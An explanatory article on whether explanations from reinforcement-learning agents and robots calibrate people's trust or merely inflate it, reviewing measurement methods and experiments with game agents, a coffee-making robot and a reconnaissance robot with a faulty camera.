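# Whether agents' explanations calibrate people's trust or only raise it

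## Trust, reliance and how studies measure them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions, such as where to move a video game character, how to steer a car or whether to enter a building. People who supervise an agent, take its advice or ride in it have to decide how far to trust it, usually without being able to see how it works. Researchers have built many tools that partly show how or why an agent acts, often hoping that people will then trust it as much as it deserves. If that works, explanations should raise people's trust in a good agent and lower their trust in a poor one.

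### Agents and what they can show people

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, or state, and takes an action. The state changes, and a formula that the designers wrote, the reward function, returns a number that is high when things went well by the designers' standard. Over many attempts the training procedure shifts the agent toward actions that bring in more reward. What comes out is a policy, a rule for picking an action in every state, and these days it is often a neural network. In the notation of Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, a policy π gives a probability for each possible action in each state, and training typically looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

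Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

the sum over time steps t of the reward R for going from state sₜ, by action aₜ, to state sₜ₊₁. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less.

An onlooker usually does not know an agent's reward function and may not be able to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a gridworld, a small game on a board of tiles, in which farmers grow crops, skeletons attack everyone and an agent steers one soldier. The designers could reward the soldier for protecting farmers, only for killing skeletons, or even for dying quickly. Someone who sees the soldier walk toward a skeleton that is threatening a farmer cannot tell which of these it is being rewarded for.

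No one can check a policy state by state, because a car on the road can meet more situations than a person could list. Huang and colleagues point out that a passenger may hear that the car has driven a million miles without an accident and still not know which situations it handles badly.

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, sorted the information an agent can give a supervisor, beyond its recommendation, into seven kinds. Some agents show similar past cases. Others show what would have to be different for the output to change, for example that a defendant aged 29 would have received a different prediction from one aged 26. Others show which inputs weighed most; for an agent that plays from the screen, this can be a saliency map, an image with the influential pixels highlighted. A confidence figure is the agent's estimate of the chance that its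 present answer is right, say 67%, while a performance record gives its past success rate, say 87%. Uncertainty information can show how little the present situation resembles the training data. An agent can also give reasons in words, as when a robot explains that it is collecting red resources because the team is short of them. Because agents act over time, researchers also show people short clips or single situations in which the agent's choice matters most.

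Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Cancro and colleagues compared two papers that seemed to agree that showing "confidence" influences people's trust, and found that one used the word to mean the system's past success rate and the other to mean how closely the case matched the training data.

### An attitude and a behaviour

Muir wrote in 1987, as quoted by Cancro and colleagues, that a supervisor must learn to match their trust in a machine to its trustworthiness and then use it accordingly. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly and miss its failures. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, much of which they blamed on false alarms.

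*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See also supplied definitions that much later work on explainable agents and robots builds on. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so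 takes too much effort. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also think little of a system and have to rely on it anyway. A change in reliance therefore does not always mean a change in trust, so studies need to measure the two separately.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capability overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Undertrust is a clearer word for the second, since it is sensible to distrust a bad agent. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) expresses the same idea by comparing the chance of success a person expects from a robot with the robot's real chance. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time, a person who expects 90% overtrusts it and one who expects 40% undertrusts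 it.

A person who has little trust in a useless robot is well calibrated, so high trust is not a goal in itself. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, observe that papers on explainable robots often give higher trust as their motive, and argue that the aim should be to match trust to the robot's real capabilities.

Two more concepts from Lee and See are useful for judging explanations. Resolution is how much people's trust differs between better and worse machines. If people rate their trust at 6 out of 10 for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time and 6.5 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, resolution is poor, whatever their average trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or moments. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a car with plenty of training data from highways and little from cities. A driver whose trust is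 specific will let the car drive on the highway but steer it themselves in the city.

### Asking people and watching them

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask participants about it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) traces most trust scales to a 12-item questionnaire from 2000 by Jian and colleagues, which covers topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity. Many experimenters use shorter measures. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), lists a group of studies in which participants rated a single sentence like "I trust the system's recommendation".

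Trust ratings are useful, and Miller himself defends them on the grounds that nobody would want an explanation that makes people rely on a system they still feel they cannot trust. But a person's rating can differ from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers on a trust scale and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Questions about intentions have the same problem, because the answers are also self-reports. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for example, uses the term "intended reliance" for people's stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks.

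Compliance, the share of recommendations that a person follows, is the most common behavioural measure for agents that give advice. It is easy to count but can mislead, because a person may "follow" advice that only repeats what she already thought. Researchers usually address this by asking for a decision before showing the advice and a final decision afterward. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them worked in steps like this. The first answers let researchers count how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The design is somewhat unrealistic, since few people outside a laboratory commit to an answer before they look at the machine's.

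Agents that act on their own need a different measure of reliance, because a supervisor can either let the agent continue or take control from it. Huang and colleagues asked people whether they would deploy a policy at all, and then whether they would take over in each situation. Taking control counts as good judgement only where the policy would have gone wrong. For example, a supervisor who takes over at every junction undertrusts a car that can handle junctions.

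In delegation, a person chooses whether to let the agent do a task or do it herself. Miller insists that she must choose before she sees the agent's answer, because otherwise she judges the answer rather than the agent. Perkins and colleagues built this kind of blind choice into a simulated search-and-rescue game. At the end of each round, the player decides whether to keep or discard what a robot partner has found, and only then learns what it was.

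In a related design, participants watch two or more agents whose quality the experimenter knows, with or without explanations, and then pick the one they would rather rely on. If the explanations help, people should pick the better agent more often. This is a clean test of whether people can rank agents, but it does not measure how much they trust the agent they pick. Someone may correctly choose the better of two bad self-driving cars and still trust it too much.

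Miller adds that trust involves risk, so participants need something to lose, typically a bonus payment or points in a game. These stakes are small, and he warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers on explainable reinforcement learning routinely leave people out of their evaluations, and that those who include them routinely settle for opinions about how clear or satisfying an explanation is. They recommend tests with right answers, such as predicting the agent's next action or picking its goal from a list. Such tests measure understanding, which can help to explain why reliance changed.

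### Why one agent is not enough

An experiment with one agent of fixed quality cannot show whether an explanation calibrates trust, by conveying how good the agent is, or inflates it, by making any agent look good. For example, a game-playing agent might win eight games in ten, while people who see no explanation expect it to win five and people who see one expect seven and a half. The second group is closer to the truth, but the same fluent sentences or handsome graphics might also have led people to expect seven and a half wins from an agent that won only three.

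Miller concludes that experimenters have to vary the agent's trustworthiness deliberately, for instance by adding random noise to its decisions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a protocol. Researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system actually is by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of the trust was warranted.

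Measuring how an explanation affects resolution takes at least four groups: a good agent and a poor one, each with and without the explanation. The explanation improves resolution if it widens the gap in trust between the two agents, but it can inflate trust at the same time. If people rate both agents 5 without the explanation, and rate the good one 8 and the poor one 6 with it, the explanation helps them tell the agents apart but also makes them trust the poor one more.

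Studies can also vary the quality of advice using only one agent. An agent that is right 70% of the time gives wrong advice in 30 of every 100 cases. If researchers know which cases those are, they can check whether people follow the wrong advice less often than the right advice. This shows whether people can tell good advice from bad, but not how they would treat a weaker agent.

### Right advice and wrong advice

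A person relies on an agent selectively if they follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call following correct advice "correct adherence". They track the following of wrong advice by measuring how often people reject it, which they call "corrective overriding".

An invented example shows what the rates do. Every decision is a choice between two options, so a person who rejects wrong advice automatically gets the decision right, and one who rejects right advice gets it wrong. Let p be the share of the agent's advice that is right, a the rate of following right advice and b the rate of following wrong advice. The share of right decisions is then

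p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

Suppose a strong agent is right 70% of the time and a weak one 40%. Without an explanation, a person follows 60% of all advice, whether it is right or wrong. With the strong agent, she follows 42 of the 70 right recommendations and rejects 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so she makes 54 right decisions in a hundred. With the weak agent, she makes 48. One explanation makes her follow 90% of all advice, and another makes her follow 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice.

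| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Right decisions, strong agent | Right decisions, weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 54 | 48 |
| Explanation that lifts all following | 90% | 90% | 66 | 42 |
| Explanation that separates right from wrong | 90% | 30% | 84 | 78 |

An experimenter who tested the first explanation only on the strong agent would report a success, with twelve more right decisions in a hundred, but the same explanation does harm with the weak agent. When a person follows all advice at the same rate f, the formula reduces to (1 − p) + f·(2p − 1), so following more often helps if the agent is right more than half the time and hurts if it is right less than half the time. Every ten-point increase in following adds four right decisions in a hundred with the strong agent and removes two with the weak one, though the person has learned nothing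 about either agent.

Measuring compliance alone would lead the experimenter to the wrong conclusion. With the strong agent, the first explanation raises overall compliance from 60% to 90%, while the second raises it only to 72%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time. With that same level of compliance, she could get every decision right by rejecting only wrong advice, or just one in three right by rejecting only correct advice.

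Accuracy alone can also mislead, as Mishra and colleagues argue about human-AI teams in general. With the strong agent, one person could get 66 of 100 decisions right by following 90% of all advice, and another could get the same score by following 60% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. If both keep these habits with the weak agent, the first will get 42 right and the second 72.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how much each kind of failing reduces performance. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, since reliance can't be measured when they agree. They compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses which advice to follow as well as the available information permits. The gap in performance between the two is the discrimination loss. The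 reliance loss is the gap between this ideal and one who is also free to follow the AI as often as is best.

Suppose the person in the invented example at first disagreed with all 100 of the strong agent's recommendations, and the information on the screen was always enough to tell right advice from wrong. If she could follow only 60 recommendations, she would do best to follow 60 right ones and reject all 30 wrong ones, which would make 90 of her decisions right. If she follows 60% blindly, only 54 are right. She loses 36 right decisions to poor discrimination and only 10 to following too seldom, so an explanation that only encourages her to follow more would address the smaller problem.

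The two rates have limits. With three or more options, a person who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so Guo and colleagues measure payoffs instead of counting errors. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, likewise measure poor calibration by the reward that a team loses when it follows the wrong opinions. Both rates also require knowing which advice was right. This is easy when an experimenter has planted the errors, but harder in the first cases, in "Game agents whose explanations raised trust", because a single move in a long game is seldom plainly right or wrong.

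## Game agents whose explanations raised trust

Several teams have built explanations for game-playing agents and counted higher trust in the agents as a success. Raising trust is one of the main goals of research on explainable AI, and possibly the main one, according to the critical review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). The explainability-trust hypothesis is the idea that explanations produce trust.

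### Amidar players that fell apart on a changed board

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) tried to show people when they could trust agents that play the Atari game Amidar. The player scores points by travelling along connected lines on a board and dies if an enemy catches it. The work was funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which had a large programme on explainable AI.

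Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe a game-playing agent that seemed to viewers to hide until enemies had passed, or to dodge them at the last moment. But when the researchers removed one enemy from the board, the agent scored much worse on average, and the more enemies they removed, the worse it did. It had apparently learned to use the enemies as cues for what to do next. The researchers compare such an agent to an actor who knows one script and has no idea what to do in a scene that the script leaves out. Their software had failed to produce sensible explanations of the agent's moves, and they spent a good deal of time debugging before they began to suspect the agent.

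The explanation that Druce, Harradon and Tittle then designed had three parts. The first was a graph, drawn as the game went on, of how well the agent was coping in the current state. One axis was the error in the agent's own forecasts,

Σ |Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)|, summed over all time steps t from the present to the end of the game,

where Q is the future reward that the agent's network expected and V is the reward that the agent went on to collect. The other axis was the distance between the current state and the most similar state in the training data, measured on the network's internal representation of the two. The second part was a set of "what if" pictures, in which the researchers had added a line to the board, filled in a line as if the player had already visited it, or moved the player. A green border meant that the agent would still score more than 75% of its usual average, and a red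 border meant that it would not. The third part put the meaning of the graph into sentences.

An explanation like this can give people reasons to distrust the agent as well as to trust it, which calibration requires. The researchers acknowledge that the forecast error can be calculated only after the game ends, so a live user could not see that graph.

Eighteen people, some with the explanations and some without, watched three agents, each trained on a different version of the board. They then answered questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.32 with the explanations and 2.6 without, and acceptance averaged 4.02 with them and 2.67 without. The difference in acceptance was statistically significant (p = .03, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect). The difference in trust was not (p = .058), although the paper's abstract reports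 a significant increase in both. The p-value for trust matches a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. A two-sided test on the same numbers would give about .12.

The participants also looked at 36 still frames from the game and predicted how each of the three agents would do from there. This is the part of the study that bears on calibration, because anyone who had learned from the explanations when the agents fail should have predicted better. The group with explanations did only slightly better. Druce and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suggest that users may not have come to understand the agent much better. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

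The higher ratings may have other causes. People in the explanation group had about 15 minutes of training with many examples, and the others had less than five minutes. All four acceptance questions were about the interface, for instance whether it was a useful aid for understanding how the player would perform, and people whose interface explained nothing had little reason to agree. Two of the eight trust questions were also about the interface. The other six were about "the Automated Game Player" in general, and people answered them after watching three different agents, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone trusted the sturdier agents more. Charles River Analytics, where Druce worked, reports the same pattern from a study in which 22 people used a system for classifying pedestrians. Explanations increased trust and acceptance but did not help people predict what the system would do.

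### StarCraft II: better predictions, no clear change in trust

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested the hypotheses that explanations based on cause and effect would help people understand an agent's strategy and that better understanding would promote trust. Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack each other.

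The researchers first drew a graph by hand showing which game quantities affect which others, with an action on each arrow. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. While the agent trained, a regression program learned from its games how much each action changed each quantity. To explain why the agent built a depot, the software follows the arrows from that action to the final reward and reports only the immediate effect and the goal. To explain why it did not build barracks instead, the software calculates what the quantities would have been if barracks had been the best choice, and reports only the difference. In the paper's example, the agent had one depot and would have needed three for barracks to be the best choice, so the explanation is that it built a depot to have more depots, with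 the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 people evenly among four conditions: video of the game alone, an older kind of explanation that named the quantities an action was likely to increase, the causal explanations, and a more detailed version of the causal explanations. Participants watched five clips, and those who had explanations could ask why the agent had or had not done something. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Out of 16 points, participants averaged 8.53 with video alone, 8.97 with the older explanations, 10.90 with the causal ones and 10.20 with the detailed version. People given causal explanations scored higher than those given only video (p = .006) or the older explanations (p = .034). If all the points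 came from correct answers, people predicted a little over four of the eight actions correctly with video alone and about five and a half with causal explanations.

This is a real gain in understanding, but it did not clearly raise participants' trust. Madumal and colleagues asked them to rate on a 5-point scale how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. None of the ratings differed significantly between groups. Even the people who had become better at predicting the agent did not rate it as significantly more predictable. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better.

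The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, "or perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second suggestion is right, the flat ratings were sensible, because understanding a mediocre player should not make someone find it more reliable. The experiment cannot settle this, because everyone watched the same agent. With 30 people in each group, it may also have missed a small rise in trust. Two years later Miller, one of the researchers, argued for varying an agent's trustworthiness.

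People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for a prediction test. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, but only 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing the agent's next action. Yet they rated the two almost equally for helping them understand the goal, at 3.56 out of 5 for the video and 3.50 for the sentence. When people felt very confident after reading the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. About half of the questions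 on the Amidar trust questionnaire were similar self-assessments, such as whether people understood how the player worked or could predict it, so the extra trust may partly have been a feeling of understanding.

### A coffee-making robot that always failed

In a more recent experiment, explanations raised both people's trust and their scores on a test with right answers, but the agent did not deserve more trust. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used agents that learn a world model, a neural network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change after each action. It added a reverse model, which takes a later state and an action and predicts what the surroundings must have looked like before. If a person expected the agent to do something else, the reverse model can generate a picture of the scene in which the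 agent would have done it. Comparing this picture with the real scene can show, for example, that the agent expected a stove that is no longer there.

Seventy people watched a simulated robot make coffee in a kitchen with odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers had deliberately trained their agents too narrowly, on a kitchen that never changed. They then either removed an object the recipe did not need, or moved, obstructed or removed an essential one, and the robot failed in all four cases. Participants identified what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of the change, so they had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of the 70 also saw pictures of what the agent had expected.

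People with these pictures found the cause 64.86% of the time, against 26.52% for the others. The pictures helped in every scenario, including when an essential object had moved (86.49% with pictures, 33.33% without) and when an object the recipe did not need was missing (27.03% with, 3.03% without). As the researchers had predicted, the group with pictures also scored higher on an eight-question scale of trust in the agent (p ≈ .034).

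That hypothesis is odd for a robot that had just failed four times out of four, because people who understood the failures had learned that it breaks down whenever someone rearranges the kitchen. The rise in trust can be defended, since a person who knows what makes the robot fail can leave the kitchen as it was and rely on the robot there. The researchers hope explanations will help users in this way, but they did not test whether people could use them to control the robot. A general trust scale also does not show whether people trusted the robot only in an unchanged kitchen or in a rearranged one too. It is even unclear what people were rating, because one statement on the scale was "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have thought "the tool" meant the error report with its helpful pictures. Their trust in the report would have been well placed, but their ratings would not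 measure trust in the robot.

### Safe and unsafe agents side by side

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) included both good and bad agents. Each agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an adversary forced harmful actions on it. The unsafe version had no protection. The safe versions each had one of three patches, which mostly worked by letting a separate safety policy take over in risky states.

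The study compared three explanations. One gave the reward the agent could still expect in particular states and the risk of breaking a safety rule. Another was a graph of the agent's overall policy, with groups of similar states as nodes and actions as arrows. The third, called xSRL, added the figures for reward and risk to the graph. The researchers assigned 270 people to nine groups, one for each combination of explanation and patch. They asked participants what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Participants also picked the safer of the two agents. The last column of the table averages their choices over the three patches.

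| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk figures | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Policy graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Graph with figures | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

People understood the unsafe agents less well with every explanation, by 13 to 21 percentage points. Adding figures to the graph helped a little with the safe agents but not with the unsafe ones, where a misunderstanding would do the most damage. An experiment with only a safe agent would not have shown this. The explanations may be part of the cause, since the graph correctly predicted the actions of the unprotected agent under attack only 42.8% of the time, and those of the patched agents about a third of the time.

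Shefin and colleagues defined the trustworthiness of an explanation partly by whether users can understand it, and they did not use a trust scale. The closest measure of reliance was whether people chose the safer agent, and their confidence did not track their accuracy. For one patch, only 40% of the people who were given the figures alone picked the safer agent, which is below chance, yet 52.6% of ratings were highly confident. For another patch, 80% of the people who were given the plain graph picked correctly, but only 42.9% of ratings were highly confident.

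The correct choices are also hard to credit to the explanations. Before answering, participants had watched videos of the unprotected agent failing under attack and a patched agent succeeding, which was enough to identify the safer one. The study shows that people can do worse with unsafe agents, but because no group saw the videos without an explanation, it cannot show whether any of the explanations improved on the video.

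### Whether more trust in a good agent is an improvement

Supporters of trust as a goal can point out that people often trust good agents too little. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues saw this in a later StarCraft II experiment, where some participants called the AI "terrible" and were reluctant to use it after a few failures, though it worked in about two thirds of the attack waves. In the invented example in "Trust, reliance and how studies measure them", a person who followed more of a strong agent's advice made more right decisions without learning to tell good advice from bad. On this view, an explanation is useful if it makes people trust a good agent more, however it does so.

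Raising trust can improve calibration if the agent is good and people start out trusting it too little, but the studies of game agents give little evidence that both conditions held. The Amidar agent was brittle, the coffee robot failed in front of everyone, and nobody established how much trust the StarCraft II player of Madumal and colleagues deserved. A trust rating of 2.6 out of 5 may be too low or too high, because nothing connects the scale to an agent's success rate. Asking people what score they expected the agent to reach, and comparing this with its real score, would have shown whether they trusted it too little or too much.

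The cause of the rise in trust also matters. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a definition in which trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust caused by fluent sentences may happen to be at the right level, but it would not protect people if developers replaced the agent with a worse one.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so variation in one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Explained systems tend to get slightly more trust, but the correlation doesn't measure whether they deserve it. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between trust enforcement, which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and trust empowerment, which gives people all the relevant information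 and lets them decide. Explanations of the second kind will sometimes reduce trust, and a study that counts only increases in trust as success will record this as a failure. They also quote the aim of DARPA's programme, which was to help people "appropriately trust" AI systems, though the Amidar paper, which the programme funded, has "Increasing User Trust" in its title.

The most serious problem for the defence is that an agent can be good in one situation and bad in the next. The Amidar agent played about as well as a person on the normal board and far worse on a slightly altered one, so a general increase in trust would be justified on the first board but not on the second. Trust has to be specific in Lee and See's sense, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues for explanations that make trust specific in high-stakes settings. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*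 similarly argues that, since no system is trustworthy in everything, people can make good use of an imperfect one only if they distrust it where it is weak.

The later StarCraft II experiment of Druce, Niehaus and colleagues tested this directly. Participants fought waves of enemies and could choose when to use an AI helper, which the researchers had built to fail in certain situations. One fault made it stop attacking and only walk toward the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After seeing explanations of the AI's actions, participants chose better when to use it and scored higher. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left to prevent the fault. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. The explanations came with contrasting examples of good and bad play and a guided tutorial, in which an experimenter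 had participants read the explanations aloud and reflect on them, so the teaching may account for part of the gain. Even then, some people understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail in that way.

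## A reconnaissance robot with a faulty camera

Most of the game-agent experiments either showed everyone the same agent or never let people rely on it. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill gave some people a perfect robot and others a faulty one, and recorded both what people thought of the robot and what they did with its advice.

The robot was simulated in a web browser. A participant had to search eight buildings in a foreign town, and at each one the robot went in first, scanned for danger and reported that the place was safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which worked against every threat but took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game and had to start the search over. Always wearing the gear would waste time and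 never wearing it would soon get the participant killed, so good advice from the robot was useful.

### How the robot forms beliefs

The robot carried a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that could spot armed gunmen, and a microphone that picked up conversations. None of these sensors is perfectly reliable, so the robot can never be certain what is inside a building. Its software plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. The model includes the possible states of the world, the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and a reward function that favors the teammate's health and penalizes lost time.

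The robot turns sensor readings into a belief, which here means a probability for each possible state. It starts with a prior probability that a building contains gunmen, takes its readings, and asks how likely those readings would be with gunmen inside and without them:

P(gunmen | readings) = P(gunmen) · P(readings | gunmen) / [P(gunmen) · P(readings | gunmen) + P(no gunmen) · P(readings | no gunmen)].

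Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of buildings contain gunmen. In the robot's model, the camera detects no gunmen in 10% of buildings that have them and 95% of buildings that don't. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 70% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of the others. If the camera detects no gunmen and the microphone picks up friendly talk, the joint probability of these readings and gunmen being present is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.012. The joint probability of the same readings and no gunmen is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.456, so the robot is 97% sure that the building is safe. If the talk is suspicious, the same calculation gives 80%.

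The robot then compares the expected time lost under each recommendation. In a later version of the game, wearing gear took 40 seconds in all and a death added three minutes, so gear was worth wearing when the chance of danger was above 40/180, or about 22%. With that threshold, the robot in the example would call both buildings safe.

Now suppose the camera is broken and never detects gunmen, but the robot's model still assumes that it works. The lack of camera detections is then worthless, and only the microphone provides real evidence.

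| Camera silent, and the microphone picks up | Robot's confidence that the building is safe | Real chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly talk | 97% | 80% |
| Suspicious talk | 80% | 30% |

The robot is overconfident about both buildings, but it reports lower confidence for the one where its advice is bad. A teammate who has seen a few verdicts turn out wrong can learn to accept those given with 97% confidence and put on protective gear for those given with 80%. If the robot's model of its own camera were accurate, its verdict would already take its doubts into account, and a teammate with the same priorities could follow it. The confidence figure is useful because the robot misjudges its camera and the teammate can learn which verdicts to distrust.

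### Sentences read off the model

The software generates explanations by filling in sentence templates with values from the POMDP. Each part of the model supplies a different kind of sentence.

| Part of the model | What it holds in this task | What a sentence built from it tells the teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Declaring a building safe or dangerous | The doctor's office is safe |
| Beliefs about the state | The chance that a threat is inside | The robot is 67% confident in this assessment |
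| Transition probabilities | What is likely to happen to the teammate | She has a 33% chance of injury without gear |
| Observations | What the sensors picked up | The sensors have detected traces of chemicals |
| Observation function | How often each sensor is wrong | Image processing misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Reward function | The value of health and of time | The gear will slow her down a little |

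To get the chance of injury, for example, the software adds up, over all possible states s, the robot's belief in s times the chance of injury in s without gear:

Σₛ b(s) · Pr(injury | s, no gear).

The recommendation and the explanation therefore come from the same calculation, so the explanation can't be a plausible story that has nothing to do with how the robot decided. But it repeats the robot's mistaken assumptions, so it doesn't protect people from them.

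### The experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 140. Each person did three missions of eight buildings with the same version of the robot. The perfect robot was always right. The faulty one had a camera that could not detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe but never declared a safe one dangerous. It was wrong about four of the 24 buildings (16.7%).

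For each robot, one group received only the verdict. A second also received a confidence figure, such as 78%. A third received the verdict and the findings of each of the three sensors. The faulty robot's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, because the microphone contradicted the camera. People who received the sensor findings could notice the contradiction themselves.

After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability on a scale from 1 to 7, and how well they understood its decision-making. The software logged their decisions. A decision counted as correct if the person wore gear in a dangerous building or went without it in a safe one.

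| | Confidence figure | Sensor readings | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.71 | 3.66 |
| Compliance | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Successful missions | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |
| **Perfect robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.18 | 6.57 | 6.39 |
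| Felt understanding (1–7) | 5.53 | 6.27 | 5.82 |
| Compliance and correct decisions | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Successful missions | 94.7% | 91.7% | 77.4% |

The perfect robot was always right, so compliance and correct decisions were the same number in its groups. Explanations had no significant effect on any measure there. With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved trust, felt understanding, correct decisions and mission success. They did not significantly change compliance, but compliance includes following wrong advice as well as right advice.

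### Which advice people followed

Wang and colleagues did not report how often people followed right and wrong advice separately, but the group averages allow an estimate of the two rates described in "Trust, reliance and how studies measure them". Of every 100 recommendations, 83.3 were right and 16.7 were wrong. People who saw confidence figures followed 84.6 and made 91.9 correct decisions. The sum of these two totals counts each piece of right advice they followed twice and each piece of wrong advice once, whether they followed or rejected it. They therefore followed (84.6 + 91.9 − 16.7) / 2 = 79.9 right recommendations and 4.7 wrong ones.

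| Faulty robot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | about 78% | about 57% |
| Sensor readings | about 91% | about 34% |
| Confidence figure | about 96% | about 28% |

These rates are calculated from group means, not reported, and assume that the robot's error rate was 16.7% in every group. The real rate may have varied a little, since people who died had to go through buildings again. The later paper *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) gives the faulty robot's error rate as 20%, which would change the estimates to 79% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice followed without an explanation, and 98% and 32% with a confidence figure. The order of the groups is the same at any error rate, as long as they shared one. Both groups with explanations had a higher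 sum of compliance and correct decisions than the group without, so they followed more right advice. The groups with explanations also followed less wrong advice, because they made correct decisions more often than they followed recommendations, while the group without explanations did so less often.

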